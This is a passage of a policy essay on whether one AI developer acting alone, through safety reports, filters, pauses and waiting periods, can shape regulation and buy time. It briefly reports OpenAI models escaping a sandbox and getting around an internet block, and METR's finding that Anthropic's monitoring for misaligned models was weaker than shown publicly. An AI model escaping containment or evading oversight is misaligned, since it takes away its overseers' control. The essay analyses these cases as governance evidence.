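Karnofsky also describes how a strict unilateral promise can make a company's evidence less reliable. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have obliged the company to slow down or pause alone, at great commercial cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed a threshold, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. The company's current Risk Reports are supposed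 to describe the level of risk without triggering such consequences. Karnofsky led the change, so he has reason to defend it. Still, a company that would lose a lot of money by reporting bad news has a motive not to find any, and a regulator should discount its tests accordingly. Having outsiders review the tests is one way to reduce this problem.

METR's reviews of these reports have been awkward for Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

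In the next round, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August 2026 report's claim that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. The three METR researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

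This review was fairly light, since it was based only on Anthropic's internal report and written before METR had its new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic did neither, and that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. When METR gained more access, it again agreed that the risk had been low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

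The reason for the agreement matters more to a regulator than the agreement itself. If the July models were safe largely because their capabilities were limited, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable. And if Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk, its next favourable report should not persuade anyone by itself. METR's criticism is therefore better evidence for outside regulation than anything in Anthropic's own account. Anthropic still deserves some credit for that evidence, because it wrote the risk report that METR criticised.

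Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, thinks people are discussing auditors before the science is ready for them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. For instance, an auditor can confirm that a company ran a test, but not that passing it means the model is safe, because training may have taught the model to do well on the test. Cotra wants companies to first publish far more concrete evidence, in enough detail for rivals to try the same methods on their own models and for outside scientists to judge the evaluators. Companies seldom share such details privately, for social and legal reasons, so they learn about each other's work mainly from what is public.

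By that measure, much of what a company learns by acting alone is lost to everyone else. A regulator can't turn a safeguard into a technical standard if the only public fact about it is that a trusted evaluator found it adequate.

### Can voluntary measures keep the law away?

A working safeguard could make regulation less likely, rather than more likely as the testbed argument requires. Legislators have limited time and may turn to something else if the companies seem to be dealing with a danger.

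*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models how companies' voluntary action can prevent regulation. In the model, polluting companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organise, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a compulsory standard. Because the companies can foresee this, they may clean up just enough that citizens don't find it worthwhile to organise.

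In a simplified version with invented numbers, a political fight would end in a law worth 10 units to the citizens, and organising would cost them 4. They would gain 6 by fighting, so voluntary measures worth slightly more than 6 would dissuade them from organising. The companies would then avoid both the stricter law and the expense of lobbying against it. If organising cost only 1 unit, the companies would have to offer more than 9. If it cost more than 10, nobody would organise and the companies would not need to offer anything.

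Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea by comparing releases of toxic chemicals across American states from the late 1980s to the early 1990s. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of how easily citizens could organise, and found that releases fell faster where membership was higher. This supports the claim that companies restrain themselves when they feel threatened, but it is weaker evidence that their restraint prevented any laws. The companies may also have been responding to customers or employees who cared about pollution.

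In the model, forestalling a law can benefit both sides, and Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which it does. In the example, the citizens end up slightly better off than if they had fought, because they don't have to organise. But AI differs from the example in ways that favour the companies. Citizens can measure a chemical release, whereas even METR's specialists struggle to say how much protection Anthropic's safeguards provide. A factory that has installed new equipment will probably keep using it, but an AI company can weaken a policy after the political threat has passed, and the public would then have to organise again.

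Anthropic's filters against biological misuse cover only its own models, so someone refused by Claude can still get answers elsewhere. If legislators take the most careful company as typical, they may conclude that the industry has the problem under control and see less need for a law that would bind every developer. A safeguard with this effect could leave the world less safe than if the company had done nothing.

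### The nuclear industry's answer

The history of American nuclear power suggests that self-regulation and law can strengthen each other. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, nuclear plant operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and grade one another's plants. Joseph Rees explained their motive in the title of his history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Another serious accident might turn the public against all nuclear plants, so each company had a stake in how the worst one behaved.

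INPO kept its reports confidential, which made plant staff more willing to be frank with inspectors. According to Rees, it also told the assembled chief executives how their plants had scored, so a bad grade embarrassed a company's leader in front of the people whose opinion he valued. But INPO needed the government regulator it worked alongside, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed its complaints on the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

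Self-regulation first delayed binding rules on training and later shaped them. In 1982 Congress told the commission to issue regulations or guidance on the training of plant staff. The commission decided in 1985 to rely on INPO's accreditation programme instead of binding rules. A consumer group, Public Citizen, sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had wanted mandatory requirements. The commission issued them in 1993. They followed the industry's existing approach to training, and the commission accepted INPO's accreditation as a way to comply. The voluntary programme gave the regulator a model that worked, but also an excuse to delay, and the delay ended only because outsiders went to court.

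AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's motive, since a disaster caused by one of them could bring harsh rules for all. But unlike the nuclear industry, they have no permanent regulator with the power to shut down their operations. The White House Accord gives nobody clear authority to step in if a company ignores it.

### Which way AI has gone

Voluntary frameworks did not prevent legislation in California and New York, which both turned the industry practice into a legal duty within about two years of the first framework. But the laws were modest, and neither state enacted the proposed rules that would have forced a company to hold back a dangerous model. The frameworks may have made it easier for legislators to settle for less, because they could require what the leading companies were already doing. But Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter California bill after heavy industry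 lobbying, so the frameworks were at most one of several reasons for the weaker laws.

Washington has come closer to the pattern that Maxwell and colleagues described. The companies made their boldest promises in September 2026, when members of Congress were demanding action before an election. That timing matches the model's prediction. According to Mascellino, President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, though the accord allows that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Basu reported that two of the people involved drew opposite lessons from the accord on the day. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and gave Trump the credit.

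Anthropic's own record on this is mixed. In the autumn, a draft bill that it had shared with Congress leaked. The draft would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules, and Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than passing nothing. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. In his November essay, by contrast, Amodei writes that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that wanted its voluntary measures to replace law would be unlikely to ask for all that, but what Anthropic says to Congress in private will matter more than an essay.

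The accord has not stopped members of Congress from writing bills, and according to Transformer none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws. The companies are due to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. If legislators then make those standards the legal minimum for every developer, the testbed will have worked at the federal level for the first time. But the accord could also help prevent a bill from passing, if legislators cite the standards as a reason to leave the bills in committee.

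## How much time can one developer buy?

Congress may take months or years to pass any of these bills, if it passes one at all. In the meantime, a developer can slow its own work and hope that safety researchers and governments use the extra time. We can measure that time by how much later the developer's own next model arrives, or by how much later anyone reaches a given level of capability, which is the delay to the frontier. A company that delays its own model by six weeks might delay the frontier by six weeks, by a day or not at all. We can also measure how much additional safety work people finish before that level is reached, because they may not use the extra time well.

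### When one company's delay moves the frontier

Suppose company A leads company B by three months and B continues at the same pace. If A delays its next model by six weeks, A is still first, so the frontier is delayed by six weeks. If A leads by only two weeks, B reaches the same level first and the frontier is delayed by two weeks. If A is behind, its delay has no effect on the frontier. As long as A's delay doesn't slow B, the delay to the frontier equals A's delay or A's lead, whichever is smaller.

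But B may be learning from A. It can copy A's published methods, steal its model, or use *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company also accelerates the field, so a leader that slows down may slow its followers too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American development would hold back Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. But they were discussing a rule for all American companies. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its imitators could distil OpenAI's models instead.

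### What Anthropic announced in November

Amodei says no incident prompted the pretraining delay, which runs from November to January. Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work. They came from the teams that pretrain models, improve them through trial and error, and run them efficiently.

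On the same day, 30 November, Anthropic announced a *waiting period*, a set time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones. AI companies already use their best models to write code and run experiments for the next generation, and a waiting period slows that loop. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei proposes that federal law start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially.

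### The estimates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, put these steps into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the results:

| Step | Main assumptions | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | Not given separately |
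| 14-day wait | Kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The *takeoff* is the period in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. That research is fully automated roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI systems, even if it could replace those systems with the best human team in the world.

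The figures are medians of wide distributions, so the delay is longer in about half of the simulated futures. Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The estimate for the 14-day wait is probably too high for what Anthropic has promised, because the company has committed to an experiment, not to keeping the wait throughout the takeoff. Lifland also calls it generous to assume that the longer wait would cover every small improvement.

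Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's latest takeoff model themselves in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. These results are consistent with Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because both come from the same model.

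That model starts from very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected full automation of AI research in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. Their largest piece of evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Changing one assumption can matter more than any of the waits. In *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the model so that AI systems improve more slowly at judging whether a research result will be useful in the real world. This moved the date at which AI beats top experts at virtually everything from June 2027 to February 2029.

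The estimates may also overstate how long one developer can delay the frontier alone. The example run that Lifland links to for the longer wait has one American company, labelled "Leading lab", and a Chinese one, so it fits either a leader with no close American rival or an American industry that waits together. The figures for Anthropic's two steps likewise make most sense as delays to the leading developer's progress, so they are closer to an upper limit on how long Anthropic can delay the frontier alone. If OpenAI were ten days behind and did not wait, a four-week wait at Anthropic would delay the frontier by about ten days.

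### Why six weeks shrinks to a few days

If Anthropic delays a training run from November to January, its researchers can spend those two months finding better training methods to use in the run. The finished model may therefore be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November. The company mainly loses the chance for its researchers to use the earlier model in their work in the meantime.

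Suppose the new model would speed up research by 10%, an invented figure. Six weeks without it would set the company back by about four days. The company would then recover some of that loss because the later model is better. The result is close to Lifland's two to three days, although the AI Futures model is far more detailed than this calculation.

Forecasters use *overhang* to mean progress that a company could make quickly once a restriction ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if developers can largely catch up to where they would have been without it. Both conditions could apply to a pretraining delay that ends in January. Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) points out that unused methods can also leak to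 rivals, which would help them while the cautious company waits.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies repeatedly. Each time, researchers continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so they lose much less than 14 days of work. But the next model arrives a little later, as does the one after that, and these losses add up. In Gould and Bostock's run, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by more than 120 days. Waiting periods also create an overhang, since the company has a stronger model ready as soon as the rule ends.

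To slow progress by much more, developers would have to cut the resources they put into the research itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that limiting capability research to 15% of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. An intelligence explosion is the runaway progress that might follow the automation of AI research. In the paper's example, a company now uses 64% of its computing for capability research, so the limit would cut that share by about three quarters.

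*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents an earlier model that also treats computing as the main constraint. In that model, if computing grew half as fast, the length of tasks AI can complete would also grow half as fast. Postponing one run would barely change that growth rate. But the model rules out runaway progress from better software alone, so it may not apply to the situation that worries Amodei.

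### Amodei's yardstick and Häggström's

Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial relative to the short gaps between American developers. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be half of it. The company announced the delay 11 days after its stock market debut, and its new shareholders may not welcome a later product. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the proceeds of the debut at $81 billion, the largest on record.

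In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates that the 14-day waits would add up to a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and that no progress would happen during each wait. He considers both assumptions optimistic and finds the offer close to worthless, because he thinks that Anthropic's plan will probably end in catastrophe and that the company should stop.

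Häggström calculates a delay two to three times as long as the model's estimates, so underestimating the delay can't be why he dismisses it. Lifland expects a shorter delay and still calls the commitment "non-negligible". Amodei and Häggström also discuss different steps and measure them differently. Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead, which indicates how much the company is risking. Häggström compares it with the time needed to prevent a disaster, which indicates how much good it might do. A delay can use up much of Anthropic's lead and still give everyone else very little time to prevent a disaster.

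Häggström's comparison is the more useful of the two for deciding how much time a developer can gain, and Amodei has made a version of it himself. In September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals fall well short of that. In their run, a legally required 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait would gain about a tenth of a year.

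### What must the time go towards?

Extra days are useful mainly when the company uses them to finish work that lowers the risk from the next level of capability and would otherwise have been finished too late. Anthropic's two stated aims, alignment and security, both qualify in principle. Better alignment mainly protects people from Anthropic's own models unless the company publishes its methods. Better security can have a wider effect, since a thief who copied the weights would get a frontier model without developing one.

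Reassigning staff may matter more than the postponement. If 100 people spent only the six weeks on alignment, they would do 600 person-weeks of work, or more than 11 person-years. If they stayed for a year, they would do 100 person-years. Some of them will need time to learn the field, so the useful amount will be smaller, at least at first. Their former teams may also make slower progress. The estimate of two to three days may not include this slowdown, because it assumes that other research continues.

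A company can increase safety work without delaying new capabilities. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that divides its computing between capability research, safety research and customers. If the company moves computing from customers to safety, customers get a poorer service but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. Gan assumes that the chance of catastrophe at full speed is either 75% or 25%. Moving computing from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers a 75% chance to 51% and a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

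Those probabilities depend on how quickly more computing turns into useful safety knowledge, which nobody has measured well. Some work, such as drafting government rules and replacing insecure equipment, also takes time however much computing a company has. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by AI company employees, lists stronger oversight among the things society may need more time for. Larsen and Dean think even their one-year delay would probably not prevent AI from taking control, so they want governments to use it to set up a more durable system. A six-week delay at one company would hardly leave time for a congressional hearing, so whatever Anthropic achieves in that time will probably have to come from its own staff.

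The value of a pause also depends on when it happens. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a company that pauses and resumes before the most dangerous period may gain no time within that period, and with a large overhang could pass through it faster than if it had never paused. Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time did good. A delay of a few days will not create much of an overhang, but it is also too short to do much good.

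One way to make a delay more useful is to end it when developers achieve a particular result, instead of on a set date. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits to pretraining and not exceed them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Anthropic's decision partly resembles this approach, since the company says it wanted a higher standard before training and would wait longer if necessary. Outsiders would need to know what that standard was and see the evidence to judge whether Anthropic met it.

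### Is it worth practising a delay?

Even a delay too short to matter in itself could teach companies how to manage a longer one. Many people now support pacing the frontier, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. Before a company can apply a waiting period, someone must decide which models advance the frontier, and whether a new model may fix a bug in software that both safety and capability researchers use.

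annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests answers to some of these questions. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The rule would cover a model as soon as it became substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, which would stop a company from avoiding the rule through many small upgrades. Developers could continue training during the wait. If they could not, they would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and would also build up an overhang of unused methods.

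A single company is well placed to try out a pause because, as Irving (2026) points out in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, it can define the pause to suit its own teams. That is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and the company can then adapt its definition so that others can use it. Lifland also sees value in practising the 14-day wait. Congress could learn from the experiment before requiring 60 or 90 days, if Anthropic publishes its definitions, the exceptions it made and how much research it lost.

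However, a two-week wait will not reveal everything about a longer one. Staff might accept two weeks without the best model but look for ways around a three-month ban. Testers may also need longer to find some faults, such as those that appear only when many AI agents work together or when one works on a task for a long time.

Anyone learning from the experiment also needs to know that it took place. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Moving more than 100 people to other work makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, argues that outsiders cannot verify even a delay in using a model internally unless they know what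 the company's computers are doing, because the company could continue the forbidden research on machines that nobody monitors. The METR evaluators at Anthropic could check the 14-day wait if the company gave them complete records of its computing, and rivals and legislators would learn much more from their report than from Anthropic's own statement that it had kept its promise.

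## Does acting alone hand the lead to less careful developers?

If the leading AI developer slows down alone, a less careful rival may overtake it and end up with the world's most capable AI. Anthropic gives this danger as its reason for no longer promising some safeguards unconditionally. In its current safety framework, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

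Anthropic repeated the argument in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, and co-founder Jack Clark. They reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and said AI systems might eventually design their own successors. They thought an effective slowdown would probably be good for the world, but wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing.

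The objection depends on five claims:

1. The safeguard costs the careful developer some capability or revenue.
2. Its rivals do not slow down.
3. The rival that takes the lead is less careful.
4. Leading the field gives a company influence over how safely AI develops.
5. That influence is worth more than everything the safeguard achieves, including its indirect value.

A developer could lose the lead through any safeguard, but the claims are much easier to defend for a pause than for a filter.

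### How much ground does a safeguard lose?

Anthropic's newest biology classifiers add about 1% to the computing that its models need. If all of this computing were taken from research, and progress slowed in proportion, the company would fall behind by less than four days a year. Strict filters can also drive away biologists and other customers, but this hasn't kept Anthropic from the frontier. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described the company as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row, while its models were refusing dangerous biology questions more often than those of its main competitors. Anthropic might have grown faster with looser filters, but a rival can hardly argue that filters like these would make it lose its place at the frontier.

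Anthropic has also survived a much more expensive refusal. Early in 2026 it would not let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. Dawn (2026) reported in June that investors had since valued the company at $965 billion, more than OpenAI, and that the dispute seemed to be easing. This is one case in a booming market, so it doesn't show that a developer could survive every such refusal.

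A pause is different because it gives up time, which is what a lead consists of. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a company six weeks behind the leader has models that can manage tasks about 77% as long, and a company three months behind has models that can manage tasks about 60% as long. Customers who want the best model would notice. (Anthropic's postponed training run probably loses it much less than six weeks, since its other research continues.)

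OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 are a test of how much ground a developer loses by stopping briefly. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Training stopped again in September after experimental models found a way around a block on internet access. That suspension lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company tightened its security and barred internet access before resuming.

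OpenAI was still one of the leading developers that autumn, so a company can evidently stop training for a week or two without falling out of the leading group. But OpenAI's pauses were brief and it had urgent problems of its own to fix, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a six-month pause.

Some safeguards even lengthen a developer's lead. If a developer makes its weights harder to steal, or stops rivals from distilling its models, it spends money and staff time but also slows the companies that were copying it. The lost-lead objection doesn't apply to these measures.

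### The nearest rivals and the least careful ones

Leads used to be longer. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, competitors took about a year to clearly match it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Google released a reasoning model about three months later, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did so after about four. Amodei now says that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

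The gap between the United States and China is somewhat wider. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's June rating of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 implied a similar gap. These figures are rough because companies can use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them.

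If Anthropic stopped for two months, the new leader would probably be OpenAI or Google, and neither is clearly less careful overall. Both companies' models refused fewer dangerous biology questions than Anthropic's in July. But OpenAI halted its own training after a model escaped, while Anthropic left its weapons classifiers off for contractors for eleven months. Amodei wrote in September that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Each developer also probably thinks of itself as the careful one, so fear of what the others would do with the lead could keep them all from slowing down.

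The evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions is stronger, since the safeguards on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K3 blocked little in outside tests. But these companies are too far behind for one American company's short pause to give them the lead. Suppose Anthropic leads OpenAI by one month and the best Chinese developer by six. If Anthropic stops indefinitely and OpenAI continues, the American lead over China falls from six months to five.

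The objection therefore tends to combine facts about different companies. The rivals close enough to take the lead quickly are roughly as cautious as Anthropic, and the clearly less cautious ones are about half a year behind. Among American companies, xAI best fits both descriptions, since it released Grok 4 without a safety report, but it would have to pass OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic.

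The lead over China limits how long all American companies can slow down together. Berkowitz quoted Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead", and noted that nobody in China was similarly changing their mind. In his November essay, Amodei argued that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz agreed that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland also accepts that the lead sets a limit, but thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. A lead of six or seven months is too short for that, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

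### A race in which a lead pays for safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models the objection mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone.

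A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that they know each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. The follower gains from this if

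*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which means *s* > Δ ÷ *e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.2, it chooses only 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. In this model a larger lead allows more safety, much as Anthropic argues.

Now suppose that the leader commits itself to a higher level of safety in advance and the follower knows it. Keeping the lead at 0.3 and enmity at 0.5, the model gives these results:

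| Leader's safety | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Leader | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | Follower | just under 0.5 | about 50% |
| 0.9 | Follower | just under 0.6 | about 40% |
| 1.0 | Follower | just under 0.7 | about 30% |

When the leader's level of caution is 0.8, the objection is right, because that caution lets a less careful team win and raises the chance of disaster. But at 1.0, the chance of disaster is lower than if the leader had kept its lead. The follower also wants to survive, and it can win without hurrying once the leader has slowed down that much. A leader that cared only about its own score would never choose 1.0, since it would lose the race, but a leader that cared mainly about avoiding disaster might.

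That result assumes only one follower. If two equally capable teams are behind the leader, neither has a lead over the other, so each keeps cutting safety to beat the other until both reach zero, which makes disaster certain in the model. The original leader would have prevented this by staying in the race at 0.6. AI has several closely matched developers, so the case with two followers is stronger evidence for the objection to a lone pause than the case with one follower is against it.

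Some of the model's other assumptions fit AI less well. Its race has one decisive winner, but AI companies have repeatedly overtaken each other, and their AI models can do harm at any stage. The assumption that safety always slows a team down is reasonable for a pause but nearly false for a 1% classifier. The teams' capabilities and enmity are also fixed, while real rivals can come to trust each other more. Enmity among American companies may already be fairly low, judging by how quickly their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay in September.

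The model also excludes indirect value. In the model, nobody copies the leader's safeguards, passes a law because of them, or learns from them that the danger is real. So although it can show how acting alone might backfire, it can't be used to judge whether the harm from losing the lead outweighs the good done by the example.

### When a good example weakens a bargain

The economist Michael Hoel described another way for a lone act to backfire in *Global environmental problems* (1991). Suppose one country cuts its emissions further than its own interests require. If countries don't negotiate, the others may emit somewhat more, because the cleaner air gives them less reason to make their own cuts. If one country cuts 10 tonnes and another adds 4, for example, the total still falls by 6. But if the countries negotiate afterwards, total emissions can rise, because the country that has already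 acted enters the talks in a weaker position.

In a simple example, two countries each have a dirty plant that emits 10 tonnes. Closing a plant would cost the country that owns it 6 units and save each country 4 units of damage. Neither country will close its plant alone, because it would lose 6 − 4 = 2 units. If both agree to close their plants, each gains 8 − 6 = 2 units, so a treaty is possible.

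Suppose that country A closes its plant first, to set an example. Country B now enjoys a gain of 4 without doing anything, and would reduce this to 2 if it closed its own plant. It keeps the plant open, and the two countries emit 10 tonnes instead of the zero that a treaty would have achieved. (In Hoel's model countries adjust their emissions by degrees, so the early mover tends to get a worse treaty instead of no treaty.)

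However, without either a treaty or A's example, emissions would have stayed at 20. If A puts the chance of a treaty at *p*, waiting gives expected emissions of 20 × (1 − *p*), compared with 10 if it acts at once. Acting alone is better unless the chance of a treaty is above 50%.

The bargaining problem hardly arises for AI filters. No company is likely to offer a rival a concession in exchange for installing a biology classifier, so a developer that installs one gives up nothing it could have traded. Rivals also have their own reasons to install filters, such as avoiding lawsuits and scandals, and those reasons remain after a competitor installs one.

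A pause is much more like a plant that a country could offer to close, because a developer that stops unconditionally can't offer to stop if others do. In June Anthropic kept that offer open, writing that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But companies may have little chance of making such a deal on their own. Amodei points out that some useful forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support. A company loses less by acting first when a deal is less likely.

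### Does a company have to lead to have influence?

Amodei accepts that Anthropic would keep some of its influence if it fell behind. A company that leads in order to improve its rivals' behaviour also makes them go faster, because a leader accelerates the whole field.

Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade. In his view, Anthropic's race towards superintelligence leads other companies to race too, and the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" are still woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that companies can spread good practices from second place, and Mowshowitz thinks this leaves even less reason to push for first.

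Mowshowitz's objection matters for the claim that rivals will not slow down. If Anthropic's new models push competitors to hurry, a pause at Anthropic should reduce some of that pressure. The effect is probably limited, because OpenAI, Google and the others would still be competing with each other, like the two followers in the race model. It is also hard to measure, because the companies also respond to investors, customers and new chips. But he is right that leading has drawbacks for safety as well as benefits, and the lost-lead argument leaves the drawbacks out.

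Whether a company that pauses loses its ability to do safety research depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that stopped training new models could still study its existing ones, and Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well. After a year or two, the company might lack the revenue to pay for computing, and its findings might not apply to its rivals' newer systems. A delay of weeks has neither effect. A good filter may even increase a company's influence with recruits, customers and legislators.

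The risk added by losing the lead is the increase in the chance that a less careful company leads, multiplied by the extra risk if it does. This can be compared with a safeguard's benefits. In an example with invented figures, a catastrophe in the coming year is two percentage points more likely under a less careful leader. A filter that makes such a change of leader 0.5 points more likely then adds 0.005 × 2 = 0.01 points of risk. The filter in the opening worked example lowered risk by about 0.06 points, so it would still be worth having. A pause that makes the change of leader 20 points more likely adds 0.4 points of risk, and would need almost seven times the filter's benefit to break even.

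If the likely new leader is nearly as careful, and the difference is 0.2 points, the same pause adds only 0.04. The case against a pause therefore depends on who would take over, and companies worried about losing the lead have a motive to assume it would be someone less careful.

### Who should set the pace?

OpenAI has raised a different objection to a lone pause. Its June 2026 *a blueprint for a federal framework* argued that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes rather than belong to "any one lab, company, or special interest group", partly because the federal government has classified intelligence that no company can match. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* the next day, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* presented the two documents as rival approaches.

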